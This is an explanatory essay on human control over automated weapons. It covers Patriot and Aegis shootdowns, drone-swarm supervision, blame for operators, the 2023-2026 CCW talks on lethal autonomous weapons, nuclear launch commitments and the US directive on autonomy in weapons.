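During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was descending toward its base in Kuwait before dawn on March 23 after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes what a board of inquiry found.

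The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, was coming directly toward them. It was a Tornado aircraft, which the program had classified as a missile based on its flight path and other characteristics. The program's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

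The crew also sent an electronic request for the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no answer. The Tornado's equipment for answering had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and had only a limited view of nearby air traffic.

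The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The crew had followed the rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing generic threats but not spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the program would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

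The crew had time to decide, but nearly everything they knew came from the program and from a request that a broken device couldn't respond to. This is strong evidence that a person adds little without independent information. It doesn't show that people in that position are useless, since the board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado. It also isn't obvious that the crew should have waited, because a real missile could have killed them.

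### 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, considered Patriot missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days.

The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, a low error rate of about one in 20,000. But they engaged only 11 targets, nine missiles and two aircraft, so 18% of the targets were friendly. With so few enemy missiles, bringing that share below 1% would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights. A crew that learns to trust the system because it is nearly always right about aircraft can therefore trust it far too much when it reports a missile.

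The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. It also wanted the system of identification signals repaired, and was "puzzled" that nobody had done this already, since the system had performed badly in many exercises before the war.

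### The F/A-18

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, gives the best account of the second shootdown in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by having crews put their launchers on standby. The program stayed in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was supposed to give people a chance to check again before firing.

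On April 2, interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the missile, but instead it found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

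The official summary differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to US Central Command, two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for a missile, and the center ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts of the order may be compatible if investigators regarded the order to make the launchers ready as an order to fire, as Hawley did, but they still differ on whether anyone meant to shoot.

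If Hawley is right, the officer in charge didn't fully understand how the standby setting stopped the weapon from firing, or forgot about it under pressure. The commanders had added a human decision, but the officer didn't know it was the decision to fire. A supervisor needs to know what each command will do in the weapon's current mode, which is harder to remember after somebody has improvised a new procedure during a war.

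In Central Command's version, the operators became more confident because a second battery reported the same missile. Ding explains that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. A second report with the same cause as the first would add little evidence that the missile was real.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, barred them from firing any shot without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorization, so the decision effectively removed the Patriot from combat. The coalition was lucky that no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

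An Army general had asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for hours while nothing unusual happened. He had warned about much of this in a 1992 working paper, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training.

After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question the program's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training substantially, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of later software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when something unscripted happened. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated,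 however many people are at the controls.

He didn't want to get rid of automatic fire. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, people who insist on checking everything can hinder the defense.

### The Vincennes

Anyone arguing for more human control has to account for the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the plane accurately, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people on board died.

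According to a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an operator picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14s used. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had to move the area he was querying by hand to follow the airliner. Shortly before the captain fired, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was actually climbing.

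The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat, several times as long as the Patriot crew had. He was also directing a gun battle at the time, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots because one of its guns had jammed. The aircraft hadn't answered repeated radio warnings. The chairman thought it unlikely that the false report of a descent alone led the captain to fire, since only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision.

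It remains uncertain why the crew misread the altitude. Ding reports several explanations, all involving the equipment as well as the people. The display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had argued in the 1970s that the display should show this. Someone may also have mistaken a falling distance for a falling altitude. Or the computer may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, which would explain why sailors who asked about the old number were told that the aircraft was descending.

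The *Vincennes* case shows that a person with accurate sensors and several minutes to decide can make a worse mistake than either Patriot crew did, but not that the program would have done better alone. Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, and the chairman noted that without the F-14 label the airliner would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". A program with a rule to shoot at unidentified aircraft that approach the ship and ignore warnings would have fired too. It would have held fire only if it had a rule exempting aircraft that were climbing or sending civilian identification codes, and an enemy pilot could learn to imitate both.

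Fourteen months earlier, the *Stark*'s crew had not defended their ship in time. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing. This was a reasonable lesson, but it made captains more likely to fire on something that wasn't a threat.

### The Gettysburg

Better technology hasn't ended such errors. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew had been dealing with a volley of Houthi drones and anti-ship missiles that came earlier than they expected.

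The Navy's investigation, made public in December 2025, is one of the most useful recent studies of human control over a weapon. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) links the shootdown to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning that day's airstrikes. The Navy also found a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the ship didn't challenge the mistaken identification strongly enough.

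A crew can have a capable radar and a person deciding on every shot and still not know which aircraft are on its own side. More time with the carrier group before the battle would have helped, as would better decisions during it.

### One supervisor and many drones

So far each crew has had one weapon system to watch. Armies would like one person to supervise many drones, and Hepworth and colleagues treat the growing number of robots per soldier as a reason to replace control with command. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle:

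Number of robots = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time the person spends on it) + 1

If a drone can work alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can handle 11 drones. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later included in this calculation the time each drone waits for the operator to notice it and work out what is happening. If that wait lasts 30 seconds, the number falls to six.

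The formula is useful for routine work, when drones need help at different times. Its estimates are much too optimistic for faults, because drones running the same program can fail the same way at the same time. The table assumes that all the drones need attention simultaneously, for 30 seconds each, and that each drone completes a decision cycle every 10 seconds.

| Drones | Wait before the supervisor reaches the last drone | Cycles the last drone completes while waiting |
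|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 seconds | 3 |
| 4 | 90 seconds | 9 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 30 |

In the most impressive test so far, reported by Julie Adams and colleagues in 2024, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles during US military exercises. Sensors on the supervisor's body suggested that the workload often became too high, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the supervisor completed the missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that the person could prevent wrongful attacks, because the robots weren't firing live weapons. An armed drone with a 10-second cycle completes 18 cycles in three minutes of overload.

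A single command that stops the whole swarm removes the queue, although it doesn't help the supervisor notice the fault. Stopping every drone because one has behaved strangely usually does little harm if they are attacking a warehouse. Stopping every interceptor defending a ship could be disastrous, so the supervisor of interceptors should have fewer to watch or be able to stop only those that share a fault.

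### The moral crumple zone

When supervision fails, the supervisor is the most obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human in a complex automated system may similarly take the moral and legal blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

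The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona is a good example of this. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the company had done too little to keep its drivers from becoming complacent. They also found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so it would be wrong to say she had no control.

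The military cases fit less well with the idea that operators absorb the blame, because the armed forces mostly let them off. The Department of Defense accepted that the *Vincennes* crew had made errors but found no culpable conduct. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado. Central Command also disciplined no one over the F/A-18, though Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order.

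But an investigation can attribute an accident to the operators without punishing them. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that blame for shooting down the airliner had fallen on the sailors and not on Aegis. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report and none to RCA, which developed Aegis. After the *John S. McCain* collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody held the software's developers accountable. Elish's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of where investigators look than as a prediction of who will be jailed.

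One reply is that fear of blame keeps people careful, as it seemed to do for the airline pilots in Mosier's experiments, but this works only if they can do something about the fault. Blaming the Patriot crew for a broken device on someone else's aircraft would not have made the next crew better at detecting one. Another reply is that the idea could become an excuse for officers who did have control. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports that the Navy found the *Gettysburg* captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it.

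A fair way to assign blame is to ask what each person could have known and done in the time available, starting with the designers. That may sometimes leave nobody with much blame, which brings back the responsibility gap. *Automation*, a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), avoids part of the problem by assigning responsibility first. It says that the user is ultimately responsible for the task, so designers must keep the user in command.

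### Whether air defense has lowered the standard

*Meaning-less Human Control*, by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, argues that the damage goes beyond individual accidents because decades of automated air defense have gradually changed what governments regard as acceptable control. As the operator's role shrank, armed forces came to treat the smaller role as normal. Everyday practice established a lower standard without any government having to announce it.

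Hawley's experience supports them. For about 20 years, he writes, American air defenses had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Officials confidently said they met the requirement even when that control meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

There are good replies to this, though, one being that practice has sometimes moved toward tighter control. The Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to decide when to fire, and the US Navy normally keeps a person's decision in Aegis. It is also hard to show that the standard was ever higher. The *Vincennes* crew made every important decision themselves and did worse than the crews of the more automated Patriots. And governments can accept limited control over a gun that shoots at missiles at sea without accepting it for a drone that hunts people in a town.

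Bode and Watts are probably right that air defense made it easier to describe a person's nominal role as control. It is less certain that this has lowered the standard for other weapons, since governments were still arguing about what the standard should be. Their argument is most useful as a warning against relying on precedent, because 40 years of military use with one person watching doesn't show that the person could have stopped the weapon.

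### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor should oversee only as many systems as they can handle when several go wrong at once, rather than in an average hour. If a commander can accept two more cycles and the supervisor needs longer than that to reach the last drone, the supervisor has too many drones.

A supervisor who only watches will miss more as the hours pass. An army could have supervisors classify some of the objects on the screen before the program shows its answer, which would keep them in practice and let them form their own judgment first. They would have to drop this task under heavy attack, so it is best suited to the long quiet periods when attention declines. Short watches would also help supervisors stay attentive.

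**Crews should test the stop in every mode.** The Patriot's standby setting failed as a safeguard when someone gave an order whose effect he had misunderstood. Crews should practice stopping the weapon with a broken link, with launchers on standby and with a missile already in the air. The display should show whether the weapon has actually stopped.

**Records of each decision** should include what the program reported, what the supervisor saw, and when each acted. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, officials first said the airliner had been diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor. The investigation corrected all three claims within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without recorded data, the crew's mistaken memory that the aircraft was descending might have become the accepted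 explanation.

A supervisor has to be able to stop the weapon without first asking a superior, and to question an order to fire. This authority has little effect if officers punish people for holding fire by mistake but excuse them for firing by mistake.

An exercise can test all of this if the crew doesn't know what is coming. Ding describes how US government auditors found, before the *Vincennes* accident, that Aegis crews in tests could work out roughly when and from where the threats would come. A better exercise would run for full watches and mix realistic simulated attacks with a friendly aircraft that doesn't answer the identification request, a false missile that appears on two radars, and a mistaken order from headquarters. The examiners would record how long the crew took to notice each fault and how many more times the weapon would have fired before it stopped. They should also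 count the simulated attacks that the crew let through, because otherwise a crew could pass by stopping the weapon every time.

The faults have to be rare, since people find common things more easily than rare ones. Putting 20 into one watch would make the crew look better than it is. Spreading them over ten or more watches is slower but more realistic. Even if the crew caught all 20, we could only conclude from the rule of three that it probably misses fewer than 15% of such faults.

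The examiners should then run the same events through the program with nobody supervising it. If it makes about as many wrongful attacks as it did with the crew supervising, the crew isn't controlling it.

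## What states have agreed at the United Nations

No treaty yet specifies how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

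In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could work on the same text. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. On September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus, though the report isn't a treaty and doesn't bind anyone.

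### From the December draft to the adopted report

The version of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained wording on which the group had provisionally agreed, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. ("GGE" is the group of experts, and "LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) According to paragraph 6 of its third part, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Paragraph 7 listed measures that governments should take:

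- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the program from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including by learning during a run.
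- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures closely resemble the limits that the ICRC recommends setting before activation. But even the December draft only urged governments to take them, using the word "should".

In den Bosch summarized the adopted report for a preparatory meeting a week later, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise that control and judgment, and lists relevant measures.

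The measures are in paragraph 36, but the numbering changed so often that "paragraph 36" can refer to different texts. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep paragraph 36, referring to a draft that still limited the number of engagements. The table shows what happened to the main points of the December draft.

| Point | December 2025 draft | By the end of the final session |
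|---|---|---|
| Name of the requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Dropped before the session began |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits | In den Bosch proposed deleting it |
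| Changes to the mission | No significant change without human intervention | Paragraph 36(d) deals with this |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | Governments "shall refrain" from it | In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on September 3 |

The restriction to military objects was probably the most important loss. Read literally, it would have discouraged any use of these weapons against people, which came close to the ban on anti-personnel weapons that the ICRC wants. In the final week, the ICRC asked for a limit to objects that are military by nature, apparently without success. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December 3 blog post, argued for returning to the ban.

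States disagreed over the deletion of a limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed it, and critics of the limit thought that restricting the "scale" of an operation already covered the number of engagements. Norway wanted the limit restored, arguing that requiring new authorization after a set number of engagements is a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. Norway has the better argument, because a commander can easily check whether a weapon may strike twice or 20 times, while "scale" is open to many interpretations.

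According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on September 3 why he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened their existing duties. He suggested that the paragraph could return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the rest of the draft as a basis for further work.

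### "Control and human judgment"

States spent a surprising amount of the last week arguing over the order of three words, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows. Israel objected that "human judgment and control" suggested a person must control the weapon continuously. It preferred "control and human judgment", as did the United Kingdom, which argued that armed forces also rely on controls that aren't human.

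Pakistan replied that "control" by itself might include a machine controlling itself. The worry was plausible. In the same debate, Finland said that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack after its operator no longer could, a safeguard that may be useful but isn't human control.

Belgium pointed out that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise, because many governments had started by asking for "meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" had been another compromise. Britain and Brazil liked it because the control a weapon needs depends on the weapon, its mission and its surroundings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. That is true, but a phrase that adapts to every context doesn't by itself rule anything out, so most of the limits have to come from the measures.

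Ukraine's delegate said the text did not fully define "control" and "judgment". The delegate added that this could be a deliberate strategy, but that governments should adopt the text "with our eyes open".

Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch similarly judged that the final report did not fully reflect three years of progress, but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

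### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding of "capable of" on the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The group had considered and rejected proposals to define the weapons by either. "Capable of" therefore widens the definition considerably. A Phalanx can fire automatically and can shoot at crewed aircraft as well as missiles, so it would seem to count even on a ship whose crew always uses manual mode and approves every shot.

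The definition only determines which weapons the rest of the text applies to. A naval crew that approves every shot should have little trouble showing control and human judgment.

The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. A weapon is still covered if they choose only a category and the system finds its own targets within it. The definition therefore excludes a HARM missile fired at a known radar, and it would exclude missiles that divide up a line of tanks their user has identified. It covers a Harpy sent to look for any radar of a certain type, and it would cover a missile that attacks any tank it finds in a set area.

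One delegation opposed a proposal to mention the moment of engagement in this exclusion. It argued, according to another United Nations transcript, that the essential question is who determines the target, not when the weapon carries out that decision. This seems right, because a person who picks a particular warship has chosen the target even if the missile takes ten minutes to arrive.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, calls the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, which limited the definition to parts the weapon needs to work. Sari's example is a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station isn't part of the weapon. In den Bosch thought the newer wording,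 "operating together", conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubts it.

The difference matters most for networks. One sensor may find a possible target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so people may be unable to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. Sari argues that because the definition depends on capability, a sensor or program might meet it just by being able to contribute to such an attack. Governments might then have to give it the legal review required for new weapons. He finds it unclear whether the group intended this breadth, though he doesn't think it is necessarily a flaw.

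A broad definition is useful because much of what determines a weapon's targets can lie outside the weapon itself. The three programs in the US demonstration of 2020 covered most of a decision cycle, although none of them was a weapon. If an army connected them to a drone that fired without approval, reviewers who examined only the drone would miss most of what determined its targets. But a review of everything that might join a network would never end. Reviewers could instead examine the combinations that an army plans to use, and prohibit others until someone has reviewed them.

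The definition may also be too narrow. The 2024 working text included weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", but the December draft and the main clause of the adopted definition omit that phrase. If an operator presses a button whenever a light comes on, and the weapon can't fire until then, the weapon could therefore fall outside the definition, because pressing the button is arguably an intervention. A program such as the Gospel also seems to fall outside it if one person approves each target and another carries out the strike.

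### Whether control can come before target selection

The drafters had to consider whether people can exercise the required control before an autonomous weapon's program selects the target. If control always had to come after that, no weapon could operate autonomously and still comply. But a commander might comply by making one careful decision at launch, however long the weapon then searches, if all the control can come beforehand. A background paper that in den Bosch gave governments in 2025 covers how human judgement and control relate to the "critical functions" of these weapons. It is included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

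During the final session he proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with humanitarian law. Governments criticized this sentence for opposite reasons. Israel feared that it would require a human determination for each use. It argued that the law is concerned with the outcome and that people can also exercise judgment through design and planning. Norway feared that a determination made before activation would be enough in every case. It noted that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess as circumstances change.

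Pakistan put the second objection most clearly. A government could satisfy the sentence by concluding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from the capacity to act, since an officer may take great care over a launch and still have no way to prevent what follows.

Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds, and seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway answered that the proposal required less than they thought. On Norway's reading, if the law calls for a judgment at a certain moment, people must be able to apply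 that judgment to the weapon at that moment.

Norway's interpretation is the most convincing because it fits the condition that a weapon must stop before its user's knowledge goes out of date. Under it, the crew of a Phalanx wouldn't have to recall bullets in the air, but a commander who can't recall a Harpy would have to keep its search short.

A short run doesn't remove every difficulty, though. Sari (2026) argues that commanders' duty to verify targets applies to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can fully meet it at the moment of activation. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of a commander who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives but doesn't know whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

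If Sari is right, anyone who defends any autonomous weapon has to accept that the program does part of the verification. This is a problem for the view that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine. One could reply that recognizing a launcher is a factual task, and that the legal assessment is deciding whether the program is reliable enough to attack launchers in this place today. That reply works fairly well for warships and radars but badly for people, because deciding whether someone is surrendering or taking part in the fighting involves both fact and law.

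### What "no constant direct control" concedes

Turkey put its own understanding of the text on record shortly before the adoption. It stated that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require "constant direct human control" of a weapon throughout its use. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit a program to act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within a mission that a person had already authorized.

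The point about constant control drew little disagreement. Norway, Bulgaria, Denmark and China said something similar. The ICRC told the group that humanitarian law doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Sri Lanka came closest to disagreeing. It called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" and asked for real-time control, although it accepted that real operations impose practical limits.

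The every-cycle reading, which requires a person to approve each use of force, had little support in that debate, even among governments that want a treaty. They mostly disagreed about how tightly people must limit a run and whether people must be able to interrupt it. The fielding reading also had little support, since even the United States wanted people to assess the effects of using a weapon and limit the harm to civilians.

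The part of Turkey's statement about obligations may matter more. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, and it understood every "must" in the text to apply to a government only to the extent of that government's existing obligations. On this understanding, adopting the text did not change Turkey's obligations.

### Where governments disagree

Governments disagreed sharply about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon. It pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration, and that armies already take such measures with their existing weapons. Canada, Australia and Israel saw them as options to use depending on the circumstances. Pakistan suggested that if the group couldn't make the list mandatory, it shouldn't make it optional either. Turkey named six paragraphs of the near-final text that it said used "must". Paragraph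 36 wasn't among them, though Turkey said there might be others.

The United States has resisted a treaty, but it tried to strengthen some parts of the list as well as weaken others. It considered three measures always necessary: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting civilian harm. It objected to a draft under which people "can" limit the effects, because the law requires them to. However, it wanted measures for canceling an attack or disabling a weapon to apply only "to the extent feasible". Feasibility is a normal standard in the law of war, but it can be misused here. An army that builds a drone without antennas has made it infeasible to call the drone back, so the test should also cover the decision to build it that way.

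Israel maintains that existing law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. It wanted to drop the rule that a human must authorize changes to the mission and instead require that changes not violate humanitarian law. A program could then extend its own search area, and people might find out only afterwards whether the result was lawful.

**Russia** told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each government should decide what form it takes. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It welcomed the report and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

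China called human control a core element and supported returning to the phrase "human judgment and control". But it wanted to delete the references to scale, duration and area and keep only the types of target, arguing that different battlefields call for different measures. It also feared that the rule on mission changes would amount to constant human control. China therefore supports the principle more strongly than the measures that would let an outsider check whether an army has followed it.

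European governments want different things. Austria wanted treaty negotiations to begin at once and argued that further discussion without that aim would settle nothing. Belgium and Ireland wanted mandatory measures. Switzerland wanted to prohibit some systems and regulate others, and thought the September 3 draft was the minimum needed to move forward. France could accept that draft, while Finland regarded the measures as examples. Britain welcomed the result and put more emphasis on preserving consensus within the CCW.

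### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW parties met in Geneva on November 16 to decide what to do next. The UN and the ICRC had jointly appealed for bans and restrictions, saying that "this year must mark a turning point", as Keaten of the Associated Press reported. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favor of a legally binding instrument, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing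 to a treaty* (2026).

On November 21, the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The Guardian attributed the failure to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) held both Russia and the United States responsible. The parties instead gave the experts two more years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The experts will meet in March and August 2027.

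The outcome is a small advance, even though the treaty mandate can fairly be said to have collapsed. The 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. Supporters of a treaty can keep arguing for a binding text over their opponents' refusal. Since the experts must also decide by consensus, two more years may produce a careful political declaration or nothing.

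The Guardian reported that the CCW hasn't produced any new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is roughly true of rules on how armies may use weapons, although a 2003 protocol covers explosives left behind after a war. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines met the same obstacle in the 1990s and negotiated their treaty outside the CCW.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same, perhaps through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no single country can block a decision. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution didn't call for negotiations to begin. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called that omission "extremely disappointing".

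A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the countries most likely to use these weapons on a large scale. It could still discourage production and use, as Asaro argued the landmine treaty has. The United States, Russia and China all take part in the CCW talks, but each can veto an agreement there. If the 2027 meetings again produce only wording that each government can interpret in its own way, states that want a treaty will lose little by negotiating one outside the CCW.

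### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision.

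This promise has little military downside. A nuclear launch is a decision that a government hopes never to make, so requiring a person to approve it doesn't slow down anything that happens often. Governments that would reject the every-cycle reading for a ship's gun can therefore accept it for nuclear weapons. The harm from a mistaken launch is also so great that waiting for a person is worthwhile even if the delay carries some risk.

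Under the commitment made in Lima, a leader could still make the final decision based on a warning that a program produced, with only minutes to check it. The 2022 promise partly covers this gap. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision to launch, but based on false information.

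The Lima statement was political and included no way to verify that either side kept to it. A year later, the same General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. The United States, by then under President Trump, voted against it, and so did Russia.

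## How the United States writes the requirement into policy and contracts

The United States has resisted a binding treaty, but its armed forces already have a written rule on human judgment, Directive 3000.09. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered another update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. The 2023 text was still in force at the time, but a newer text may have applied to weapons approved since the deadline.

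### What the directive requires

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate rule requires whoever authorizes or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

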